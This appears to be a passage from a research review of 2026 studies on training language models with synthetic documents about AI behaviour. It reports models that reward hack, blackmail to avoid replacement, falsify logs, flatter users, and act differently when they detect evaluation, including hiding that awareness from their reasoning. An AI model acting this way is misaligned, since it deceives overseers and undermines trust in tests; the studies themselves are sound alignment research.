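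In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable and as a way for developers to find and fix weak points. They hoped to prevent a known side effect, in which a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks becomes dishonest and harmful in unrelated situations. The documents changed the model's stated opinions, and it defended the new ones in debate. But when reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Part of that gap existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had made the model behave worse in one of the tests.

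A second experiment in that study more closely resembles the toy environment at Anthropic. Jose and Stastny wrote documents describing reward hackers as people or systems that judge actions by their consequences. Neither the documents alone nor learning to cheat alone changed the model's answers to ethical questions much, but a model that had both gave substantially more answers that appealed to consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association for later training to bring out, but do not easily break one that pretraining has established. They tested one model and one environment, and they say the contrast between new and existing associations simplifies several factors they did not separate.

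Some apparent relapses are effects of later fine-tuning that also appear in models without the earlier training. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes models that had learned not to be swayed by cues in the prompt. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, they followed the cues more often again, and Google's Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement, depending on the method. But cue following also rose in the original Gemma, which had never had the corrective training. After subtracting that rise, the researchers could not distinguish the relapse from noise for any method used on Gemma. In the toy environment, cheating likewise increased in all the models, so only the extra reward-seeking reasoning can count as a return of what the documents taught.

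The method that suppresses a trait best at first does not always keep it suppressed. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations to teach OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, then tried to train the habit away. Supervised training on honest answers cut the cheating rate from 70.3% to 5.9%, and ordinary reinforcement learning cut it to 6.6%. Across their experiments, supervised training often left the habit easy to reactivate with further fine-tuning. Their own method was a form of reinforcement learning that starts some practice replies partway through a bad answer so that the model learns to recover. It held up better in most settings, but in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, supervised training lasted longer against heavy retraining on the original cheating data. Hu and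 colleagues found that supervised training removed more of the documents' effect, but they ran the toy environment only on models with supervised training, so nobody knows which kind of suppression would have lasted longer there.

Training on documents may also protect a trait from later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. The documents about Claude fall between the two, since they looked like pretraining text but came in one block at the end. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to avoid self-interested misconduct. One had learned from example answers alone, and the other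 had first trained on documents describing the outlook behind those answers. Under further training on ordinary, unrelated replies, the version without documents lost up to 88% of its improvement, and the version with them lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the documents and examples taught the same thing, whereas at Anthropic the later training opposed what the Pro documents taught.

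## Stories of well-behaved and misbehaving AIs, tested in two training pipelines

The model was trained on the documents about Claude in one block, after the rest of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and mixed documents about AI behaviour into pretraining from the start. Their main result was a large fall in misaligned answers, and the fall persisted after post-training. A misaligned answer here is a choice that developers would not want an AI to make, such as deceiving an overseer or resisting shutdown. Two months later, researchers at OpenAI trained a far more capable model on some of the same documents. Outside the original multiple-choice questions, they found no consistent difference between the effects of stories about good AIs and stories about bad ones.

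### Models that differed in what they were told about AI

The models had 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in midtraining. The unfiltered model received all of this text. For the filtered model, the researchers used a keyword list to remove documents about AI and stories about hostile machines. This removed about 9% of the pretraining data.

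Two other models received the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data (5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining). The documents describe an AI in a high-stakes situation, which makes the responsible choice in the alignment set and the harmful one in the misalignment set. Both sets include research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots, and explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

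Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test questions from texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which AIs behave well in similar situations and about 2,800 in which they misbehave. The 1,503 questions based on a textbook had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to situations that the documents did not cover, but they share an author, a format and many themes with the other questions.

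Every model went through the same two stages of post-training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, and the second was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. Both stages included safety examples, mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests rather than about deception or seeking power.

The researchers also trained versions on only 500 million tokens of the documents, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. For the last column, the model had a system prompt describing it as "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

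| Documents added | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 |
| None (filtered) | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| Alignment, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 |
| Alignment, midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 |
| Alignment, after midtraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| Misalignment, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 |
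| Misalignment, midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 |
| Misalignment, after midtraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 |

After post-training, the model trained with alignment documents throughout gave 9% misaligned answers, and the unfiltered model gave 34%. If the target is zero misaligned answers, uptake was 0.79 in the base model and 0.72 after post-training, so post-training removed very little of it.

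The starting point may make the effect look larger than it is. The unfiltered base model scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. It also had the strongest preference for one answer position. Because the researchers averaged over both orders, a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50% whatever its dispositions. A score of 9% is also not unusual for a finished model of this size. OLMo-2 7B, an open model released before the documents existed, scored 8% with the same prompt. A better training pipeline might have had the same effect without the documents.

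### Misalignment documents that improved the model

The base model that received the misalignment documents throughout training gave slightly more misaligned answers than the unfiltered model, as expected. Surprisingly, after post-training only 21% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. With a target of 100%, uptake fell from 0.11 before post-training to −0.19 after it.

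Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, and they cite earlier work that found this for other undesirable behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, because this model's misaligned answers had already fallen substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before post-training began. The proportion of misalignment documents in its training text had not changed, and the researchers found no obvious error in their setup that would account for the fall. They trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so the fall could also be due to chance.

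Misalignment did persist in the two models that received the documents during or after midtraining. They gave about 42% misaligned answers at the end, 9 points more than the unfiltered model. The uptake was about 0.13, which is modest for documents in which the AI always chooses badly. The effect was smaller still under a prompt that said only "You are an AI assistant". These two models then gave about 47% misaligned answers, against 41% for the unfiltered model, and the gap on the textbook questions was 4 points or less.

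The timing of the misalignment documents mattered more than their quantity. The model that received them throughout training was trained on eleven times as many tokens of them as the models that received them only late, yet it behaved better than all of those models. The alignment documents showed no such reversal and worked at every stage.

### Signs of a narrow effect

The first study already contained evidence that its documents worked best when they resembled the test. Tice and colleagues tried two sets of fiction in midtraining. One consisted of 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. This set had about 880 million tokens, compared with 500 million for the alignment documents used in midtraining, but it reduced misaligned answers far less. The other set, about a virtuous invented entity, also did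 much worse than the alignment documents. When the prompt told the model that it was this entity, it gave fewer misaligned answers than the model trained on unfiltered data. However, its own training data had been through the AI filter, which reduces misaligned answers by itself.

Tice and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. Novels are mostly plot and scenery, and they seldom show the AI in the high-stakes situations that the questions describe. The alignment documents may also have done so well mainly because they resembled the questions.

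The documents had less effect on other tests. They made little difference to the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and post-training removed most of their effect on darker traits such as psychopathy. The documents also gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful answer becomes harmful in general. When the researchers fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, including the one that had given the fewest misaligned answers beforehand.

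The questions are also an easy kind of test. GPT-5.2 gave less than 1% misaligned answers when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. Tice and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions are valid. It also means that a model can recognise the approved answer without being inclined to act on it. Picking a letter beside a described action is somewhere between recalling information and taking the action.

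### The same documents before reasoning training

Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI started with a model the size of o4-mini (a 2025 reasoning model) that had finished ordinary pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the alignment documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of misalignment documents. A third copy, the baseline, skipped this stage.

All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning questions, with rewards for answers that could be checked. Afterward they scored similarly on science and programming tests, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the results below.

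The three models ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions from the earlier study, with the model trained on alignment documents best and the one trained on misalignment documents worst. The gaps were smaller than those between the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models gave far fewer misaligned answers than the smaller models had.

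The order did not hold on seven chat tests, including compliance with OpenAI's own rules for its models, deception in conversations from real ChatGPT use, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The two document-trained models scored about the same on five of the seven. The model trained on good stories behaved better in the blackmail scenario, and the model trained on bad stories scored higher on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the baseline on every test.

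OpenAI also ran agentic tests, in which the model takes a series of actions instead of writing one reply. Some measured covert rule-breaking, and others used impossible programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The model trained on the alignment documents did best on tests of collusion between AIs and of falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents. Averaged over all the agentic tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

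OpenAI left safety training out of the later training because it could have added to the effect of the documents or interfered with it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a preference model that penalised lying could explain why Claude's open deception disappeared. Nothing in OpenAI's pipeline was aimed at behaviour, but OpenAI reports that training on mathematics and code alone tended to remove even the effects close to the documents.

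That is surprising in light of the Price equation, since a grader that checks sums should give the same scores whether or not a model would deceive its overseer. But in its simplest form the equation covers only replies to the training prompts. It doesn't describe how practice at algebra changes a model's answers about being shut down, or the supervised fine-tuning that came first.

"Fading" may also be the wrong word for the chat and agentic results, because the documents may have had little influence there to begin with. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, which could bring the models closer together even if none of them had lost any of the documents' effect. The clearest evidence that this effect was limited is that the finished models differed on questions resembling the documents but not on most of the chat tests.

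### Does any talk of misbehaviour help?

OpenAI's explanation for the odd chat results is that both sets of documents made alignment failures more noticeable to the model. A model that already has a clear idea of deception or sabotage might need fewer examples to learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. On this account, the subject of the documents matters more than how the AI in them behaves.

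A little arithmetic separates the two influences. Let A be the alignment score (the percentage of aligned answers) after training on alignment documents, M the score after misalignment documents, and B the baseline score:

effect of the portrayal = (A − M) / 2

effect of the subject = (A + M) / 2 − B

On most of OpenAI's chat tests, A and M were about equal, so the effect of the portrayal was near zero, while the effect of the subject was zero or positive. For the small models, the same calculation gives different results depending on when the models received the documents. Those that received them throughout training scored 90.7, 79.1 and 66.5 after post-training, so the effect of the portrayal was about 6 points and the effect of the subject was about 18. For those that received them only in midtraining, the effect of the portrayal was about 14 points and the effect of the subject was about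 5.

The calculation assumes that good and bad portrayals have equal and opposite effects. If good portrayals have a stronger effect, the calculation credits the subject with some of the effect of the portrayal. Still, subject and portrayal can clearly both influence the model, and their balance seems to depend on when the documents are used in training.

There are two reasons to doubt the salience hypothesis. It depends on the later training teaching good behaviour, but OpenAI's later training consisted of mathematics, code and reasoning problems. Also, if any discussion of misbehaving AIs helped, removing it from the web text should have made the model worse, but the filtered model gave fewer misaligned answers. However, the web text lacked the synthetic documents' explanations of why an AI chose one action over another, which may have made a difference.

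OpenAI also had no control for the effect of extra documents in general, since its baseline skipped the stage. A later experiment suggests that this omission matters. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) wrote documents about AIs that behave badly only in a "quarantine" mode. They then fine-tuned models on harmful advice, with a prompt saying the mode was on, and tested them without that prompt. The documents were meant to confine the bad behaviour to that mode, and in a 120-billion-parameter model they reduced misaligned answers on a range of other tests by about 20 percentage points on average. But documents that gave the mode a harmless meaning, such as relating every question to baking, still reduced them by about 13 points. OpenAI would need a similar set of documents on an unrelated subject to know how much of the shared improvement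 came from discussing alignment.

Another possible explanation is that the documents taught the model to recognise tests. A model trained on stories about AIs under observation could suspect that an unlikely blackmail scenario is a test, and behave well for that reason. OpenAI raised this possibility but didn't measure it. A first check would be to count how often each model's reasoning mentions being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

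### Which differences could explain the disagreement?

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Stage | Throughout, in midtraining only, or after it | After pretraining |
| Dose in each direction | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million when late | About 340 million tokens |
| Ordinary text mixed in | About 99%, or 50% after midtraining | None |
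| Later training | Supervised and preference training, with safety examples | Supervised training and reinforcement learning on reasoning, without safety examples |
| Main tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agentic tests |
| Starting level | 34% misaligned answers | Far fewer misaligned answers |

The stage at which documents were added is a poor explanation, because Tice and colleagues found that documents added late changed base models more than documents added throughout training, and the effect of late alignment documents survived their post-training. OpenAI points out that the effects of earlier documents might last better under reinforcement learning, but neither team has tested this.

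The doses were also fairly close between OpenAI's model and the small models that received documents late. The small models reached roughly their final scores early in midtraining, so fewer tokens would probably have been enough for them. A bigger model could still need a different amount. O'Brien and colleagues varied the dose in their 120-billion-parameter model and found that misaligned answers fell until the documents reached 300 million tokens, then rose. On questions like those in the fine-tuning data, the rate was 26% at 300 million tokens and 38% at 1.8 billion. They suspect that beyond a certain point the examples of bad behaviour become more salient than the condition attached to them. If so, salience would do harm, whereas OpenAI supposes that it helps. Neither team has tested its idea directly.

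OpenAI mixed no ordinary text into its documents, which might have made the lesson more artificial. Jose and Stastny varied the share of ordinary text mixed with their own documents, which were meant to stop a model that cheats from becoming misaligned in general. The documents raised misalignment scores above the baseline when half the mixture was ordinary text, and the scores were slightly higher at 90% and 99%. More ordinary text did not help in their experiment, although it might have helped OpenAI's model.

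Later training is a more plausible explanation, and some evidence for it comes from another setting. Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about a charter of fair-trading rules, then taught it a task in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When they taught the task with supervised examples, the documents raised the rate of charter-following in later tests by 34%. When they used reinforcement learning with no written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, though the model could still state the rules it was no longer following. This fits OpenAI's result, but in that experiment the model practised the same decision that the researchers were testing, while OpenAI's reinforcement learning used unrelated problems.

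Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates of misaligned answers barely changed. So training on code does not always remove the effect. In OpenAI's pipeline, reinforcement learning, written reasoning or the length of training could each have removed it, and the existing experiments can't separate these explanations.

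The starting level of misalignment can explain only part of the disagreement. OpenAI's baseline already gave few misaligned answers on the multiple-choice questions, which could explain why good stories helped only a little. But a well-behaved model has plenty of room to get worse, so the low baseline can't explain why bad stories did so little harm.

The kind of test is the best-supported explanation for the missing chat and agentic effects, since OpenAI observed the gap on some tests but not others in the same models. It does not explain why the gap also shrank on the multiple-choice questions. Some kinds of document can affect results on agentic tests, since documents about a model's values reduced agentic misconduct in experiments at Anthropic when matching fine-tuning followed.

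No one has isolated the effect of model size in this setting. O'Brien and colleagues ran their method on three models from one family and found it ineffective at 30 billion parameters, effective at 120 billion and mixed at 550 billion. They had tuned the method on the 120-billion-parameter model, so these results are better evidence about tuning than about size. Their experiments also show that relying on a single run is risky. When they used reinforcement learning to teach harmful advice, only one of their sets of documents about unsafe behaviour kept that advice inside the special mode in every run.

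Geodesic Research, the Cambridge non-profit behind the first study, has since written that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through production post-training. It has moved away from training models from scratch and now mostly uses a 120-billion-parameter model that it considers roughly as capable as o4-mini. It plans to give such models different kinds of midtraining and early fine-tuning, then train them with reinforcement learning on agentic tasks to see which ones resist becoming misaligned. Korbak now advises the group, and he and Tice both co-authored the quarantine study.

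## Two projects that added examples to the documents

The documents in OpenAI's later training contained no examples of the behaviour, so we can't tell from its weak results whether descriptions have more effect when examples accompany them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried combining the two on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, and published an informal account in June 2026. Other researchers combined documents and examples to build test models that write code differently when somebody is evaluating them. Neither group set out to measure the effects of documents and examples separately, but their results give some idea of what each contributed.

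### Two ways to teach Gemini a trait

The team started from a short bulleted list of good traits. It hoped Gemini would learn from the list principles that would still guide it in situations far from its training data. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned the list into two kinds of text.

The midtraining documents were Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers set in a world where Gemini already had the traits. The midtraining closely followed Model Spec midtraining, an earlier method in which a model trains on text about its values before it trains on chat examples. The other kind of text was chat data, where each example paired a single request for difficult advice with a reply that showed a trait.

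To make a chat example, Gemini 3.1 Pro took one trait and invented a situation in which that trait would affect the right answer. A critique stage checked that the request was realistic and would bring out the trait. Looking at how a model answered the request without instructions helped, since a reply full of platitudes meant that the request needed more specific detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered with the trait in its system prompt, along with instructions not to exaggerate it or mention the list, and revised the answer in a separate conversation. An automatic grader discarded poor examples, and a further step removed near-duplicates. The team deleted the system prompt before training so that Gemini would learn to answer this way without it.

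The team measured behaviour with four tests, each unlike the chat data in at least one respect.

| Test | Situation | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion validation | Gemini plays a therapist, and another model plays a client with escalating delusions | Endorsing the delusions |
| Constraint violation | Gemini uses tools to reach a goal under strong pressure to perform | Breaking a constraint to reach the goal |
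| Agentic misalignment | Gemini handles emails and meets a conflict with its goals or a threat to its autonomy | Harmful actions such as leaking information |
| Audit | Another model spends five turns trying to make Gemini violate a listed trait, changing tactics as it goes | Violating the trait |

The chat examples improved the results on all four tests, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. Midtraining improved results on most of the tests, and its gains often added to those from the chat examples. Scores for general chat quality and programming stayed mostly flat. Preference training sometimes gave slightly better results than ordinary examples, but it was harder to keep stable, and the team doesn't recommend it.

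The audit is weaker evidence than the other three tests because the team used it to guide improvements to its method and because it tests the listed traits directly. But it can reveal failures that don't show up in a single reply, such as the model dropping a correct opinion when the user pushes back.

### Naming the traits without showing them

The team tested recall with open questions such as "What are three important values?" A grader scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched a trait on the list, and the final score was the average. Midtraining raised this score much more than chat examples alone did.

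The early midtrained models improved on this test before any test of behaviour. They could name more of the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The same gap had appeared in 2023 with the invented chatbots, in much weaker models and with much simpler traits.

The recall test is less demanding than it may seem. A question about important values doesn't mention Gemini, so a model could answer it well just because the documents keep using words like "honesty", even if it hadn't connected honesty with its own conduct. The team did not try to find out which of the steps between recall and enactment had failed.

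### What changed before midtraining helped

The team spent many weeks of staff time on midtraining without a positive result, and the models often lost much of their general ability. The team then changed several things and began to see improvements.

One change was to train on the documents before teaching the model to chat. Early attempts started from a version of Gemini that had already learned to chat, and the team suspects that training on the documents removed some of that skill. Later attempts started from a model that had only been pretrained.

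The team also began having Gemini 3.1 Pro plan each document in more detail before writing it. The plan specified what trait the document would illustrate, how the trait would appear in Gemini's actions, and why those actions showed the trait. For example, a document about Tessel, the invented file-management AI, might illustrate caution about deleting files. Tessel could show this caution by listing the 212 files in a folder and waiting for an answer. The "why" could come from a colleague quoting Tessel's explanation that these may be the only copies, from an observer working it out, or from the consequences of Tessel's actions.

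Some of the improvement may have come from the worked examples that such a plan puts in the documents. The Gemini team did not test documents without them.

A critic model checked the first draft for unnatural writing and weak illustrations of the trait, and ideally rewrote the document from scratch. The team recommends saving the best model for this stage when the budget is tight. A critic that could rewrite the whole document sometimes did better than the same model writing one in a single attempt, even when the first draft was bad.

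The critic also had a list of stock plots to avoid. In the most common one, a character criticises Gemini for something it did, then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. The team thinks this sent a muddled training signal. This may be because much of such a story is complaints about the behaviour, which the model learns to predict along with the change of heart. The list also included what the team calls propaganda, meaning corporate-sounding praise with no incident to support it.

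Stock plots can't be spotted in a single document, so the team built a tool to find them. A language model read batches of the data and listed recurring patterns, a second step merged the lists, and a grader counted how often each pattern appeared in a larger sample. The tool also works on chat data, where the team had run into a similar problem when it tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of unclear requests. Each example was reasonable by itself, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

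Conditional probability explains how this can happen. Let X mean that the request is unclear and Y mean that the model asks for clarification. If every training example has an unclear request, then P(X) = 1 and

P(Y | X) = P(Y)

so "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask" fit the data equally well. Only examples with clear requests can tell the two rules apart. The team thinks that documents generated from a short list of traits cause the same problem, because every document forces a trait into the story. Its most successful trait document also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. For the chat stage, mixing in ordinary conversations helped to cover the many requests that had nothing to do with any trait.

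These changes are the main differences between the datasets that worked and those that didn't. The team did not test them one at a time, so any of them could be irrelevant.

The team tested only one suspected flaw by itself. When a model did worse on the delusion test, the team blamed the many training replies that opened by validating the user's feelings, so it removed them and retrained. The share of answers with such openings fell from 26% to 20%, but the model endorsed delusions about as often as before. If this plausible explanation was wrong, some of the explanations for the midtraining failures may be wrong too.

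### Type hints as a sign of being tested

The second group of models has a trait that is easier to measure. For *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues wanted a model that changed its behaviour in a harmless and visible way when it was being evaluated. They trained Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, to write type hints in Python code for evaluators but not for ordinary users. A type hint is an optional note that gives the kind of value a variable should hold, such as a whole number, and the program normally runs the same without it.

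The simplest version of the model was trained only on documents stating that evaluators prefer professional code with type hints and that users prefer minimal code. A researcher at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later measured how often it wrote type hints when prompts stated explicitly whether it was being evaluated or in real use.

| Model | Told it is being evaluated | Told it is deployed |
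|---|---|---|
| Original Nemotron | 11–12% | 11–12% |
| After documents, with reasoning | About 70% | 12% |
| After documents, told not to reason | About 25% | About 11% |

Under the evaluation prompt, uptake was about 66% when the model could reason and about 15% when it could not, against a ceiling of 100%. The 66% result is a clear success for documents without any demonstrations.

It was also a fairly easy case. Nemotron already knew how to write type hints, and the prompt announced the evaluation. The documents described what readers of code prefer, so a model trained to be helpful had a reason to act on them whether or not it had learned anything about itself. Even so, most other prompts that UK AISI tried produced a much weaker effect, although they meant nearly the same thing.

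Much of the effect came through the model's written reasoning. When the model could reason, nearly all of the additional type hints came with reasoning that mentioned the evaluation. The researcher then regenerated those answers until the reasoning no longer mentioned it, and the model still wrote type hints about half the time. The size of the effect that remains without such mentions depends heavily on the model. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), removed all the mentions they could detect from a Nemotron model's reasoning and found a gap of 7.0 percentage points between evaluation and deployment. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the gap was 65.3 points.

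Hua and colleagues also made a more complicated version, whose documents introduced a fictional evaluation company, Wood Labs. The model was supposed to treat any contact with Wood Labs as an evaluation, whatever else the prompt suggested. It had to connect Wood Labs with evaluation and evaluation with type hints, two steps like those in the 2023 alias experiment.

Training on the documents alone did not reliably produce the intended behaviour. In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* (2025), Kroiz, Kocher and Hua studied the model before it had trained on any examples. It generally wrote more type hints as the prompts pointed more strongly to evaluation, even without reasoning. But when the system prompt mentioned Wood Labs and the user talked about deployment, the model often failed to conclude that it was being evaluated.

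When the model could reason, instructing it to decide first whether it was in evaluation or deployment made a 35% difference to how often it wrote type hints. Without reasoning, the instruction made almost no difference. This is consistent with the model having learned the rule but often failing to recall it at the right moment.

### What training on examples added

Hua and colleagues dealt with the missed Wood Labs cue through expert iteration, in which researchers collect a model's own answers, keep the ones that show the desired behaviour, and train the model on those. This helped on some prompts, but on UK AISI's prompts the Wood Labs models, including those that had been through expert iteration, wrote type hints less reliably than the simple model. The Wood Labs models and the simple model had also trained on different documents, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples.

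*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used a similar method with a trait that isn't limited to code. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 90 million tokens of documents describing the X100 series, a fictional family of models that print the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After this training, the model could print the symbol in its answers, but it also reasoned at length about whether it should.

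It is unclear how often the model trained on documents alone did so, because the paper's tables of symbol rates cover only the original Qwen and the finished model. A separate word count found the symbol in 56% of the outputs from the model trained on documents alone, compared with about 1% for the original Qwen. That count seems to cover the reasoning rather than the visible answers, since the finished model scores only 0.5% even though it prints the symbol in nearly every answer to some tests.

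The researchers then kept evaluation answers that contained the symbol and answers to real users that did not. They edited out the reasoning about tests, then trained the model on 5,000 of the edited answers and about 32,000 preference pairs. They wanted to stop the model from talking about evaluations, but the examples also demonstrated when to print the symbol.

How often the finished model printed the symbol varied greatly with the kind of test. Under a system prompt that called it an X100 model, it did so in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice exam and 14.8% of answers to real users' messages. On harmful requests the rate was 5.0%, but it rose to 94.3% when the system prompt added that the model was being evaluated. In simulated office scenarios the rate stayed below 1% even with that addition.

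The documents described a rule for all evaluations, so a model that had fully adopted it would have printed the symbol in the office scenarios too. The researchers note that these scenarios look very different from the benchmark-style prompts in the fine-tuning data. The examples appear to have produced reliable behaviour on prompts with a similar format, and the general description did not extend that behaviour to the office scenarios.

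Later training can also affect a trait described in documents without including examples of it. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, trained four open models on documents claiming that language models write type hints only when AI researchers are evaluating them. They also trained versions of each model to agree with users' opinions. The test prompts never mentioned evaluation and differed only in whether they read like a researcher's writing or an ordinary user's. In three of the four models, the sycophancy training significantly strengthened the link between this difference and the use of type hints. Baek and colleagues conclude that sycophantic models are more sensitive to signs of evaluation. Sycophancy training might also make a model more willing to act on what the documents said. These comparisons don't measure the effect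 of the documents alone, only what the sycophancy training added.

### When damage looks like a trait

The synthetic chat data for Gemini contained no tool calls, the commands a model issues to run a program or send an email. Training Gemini on this data without ordinary chat data sometimes made it worse at using tools. A model that can't use its tools won't break the rules with them in the constraint-violation test, and it may invent a reason for not acting that reads like a principled refusal.

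The measured rate is roughly a product:

violation rate = P(the model can use the tools) × P(it breaks the constraint when it can)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model can use the tools in 95% of runs and breaks the constraint in 40% of those, for a violation rate of 38%. If training leaves it able to use the tools in only 50% of runs, and it still breaks the constraint in 40% of those, the violation rate falls to 20%. The model would seem much better behaved, even though it breaks the constraint just as often when it can use the tools. Testing it on harmless tasks that need the same tools would reveal the lost ability.

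Damage to a model can also hide a trait, as broken code could in the type-hint models. When Baek and colleagues directly altered a model's internal activity, they reported no score for any setting where more than 10% of the programs were invalid.

Loss of reasoning could be especially misleading, because a described trait that depends on written reasoning could disappear even if the model still knows the description. The simple type-hint model's rate fell from about 70% to 25% when it was told not to reason. Arcadia Alignment found that a public test model trained to defer to users formed its reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% before training, though the unusual chat format used in its training may have caused this drop instead of the documents.

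Leaked training text can bias a test in either direction. One of the models Arcadia Alignment examined had learned to flatter users, partly from documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. When asked what inspired an author to write a book, it cited PRISM-4's habit of offering personal praise. A grader that searched for words about praise might count this answer as flattery, even though the model didn't flatter the user. In about half of the leaks unrelated to the prompt, the model presented its own trained quirk as a documented fact.

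However, a lower score on a general test isn't always a sign of damage. Some of the models had learned to be poetic or humorous, and one commenter pointed out that such models would probably follow precise instructions less well. Their lower scores partly reflect the trait they were trained to have.

The § model lost some ability too. Its score on the multiple-choice exam fell from 91.5% to 88.4%, and the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 90.6% to 83.5%. Its outputs, including the reasoning, were also often between a fifth and a half of their former length. The researchers wanted the model to stop mentioning tests, and shorter reasoning gives it fewer chances to do so. Remarks that a question looked like a test item fell from 10.1% of reasoning traces to 3.4%, which the shorter outputs might largely explain. Remarks that the user meant to evaluate the model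 fell from 8.8% to 0.3%, probably too large a drop to come from length alone.

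## Documents about values followed by matching fine-tuning

The Gemini team modelled its midtraining on Model Spec midtraining, a method that Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced in May 2026. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. The method first trains the model on documents that explain the values in the spec, then fine-tunes it on a narrow set of chat examples that fit those values. A few examples are usually compatible with several values, and the documents are meant to determine which one the model learns.

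### The same examples after different documents

In one experiment, Li and colleagues used chats in which the assistant favours cream cheese. They first trained one model on documents that linked cream cheese with affordability and another on documents that linked it with America. After training on identical chats, the first model could then favour affordable things in general, and the second American things.

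Li and colleagues found that the documents could shape what models learned from later fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues found a starker effect in an invented trading game. Fine-tuning on the same examples produced either a model that followed a trading charter in 90% of test cases or one that maximised profit in 92%, depending on which documents the model had first been trained on.

The chat examples also come from the spec. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), which reused this half of the method without the documents, describes giving a language model the spec for one value and having it write prompts and answers that express the value. A filter then removes answers that are poor or stray from the spec, leaving about 5,000 examples per value.

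Li and colleagues also tested whether documents about values reduce harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional workplace scenarios. The fine-tuning set had 9,963 examples with written reasoning. Baines and colleagues later retested the released models, and the table shows how often each model misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, retest | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, retest |
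|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 54% | 51% | 68% | 67% |
| Examples only | 14% | 14% | 48% | 48% |
| Documents, then examples | 7% | 11% | 5% | 3% |

In Qwen2.5, the documents removed nearly all the misconduct that remained after training on the examples. Uptake in the retest was 0.93, with a target of zero and the examples-only model as the control. In Qwen3 it was only 0.24, because the examples had already removed most of the misconduct and the documents reduced it by another three points. Both values may overstate the effect of the documents' content, because the examples-only models had no extra training on other text.

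### Documents about Claude's constitution

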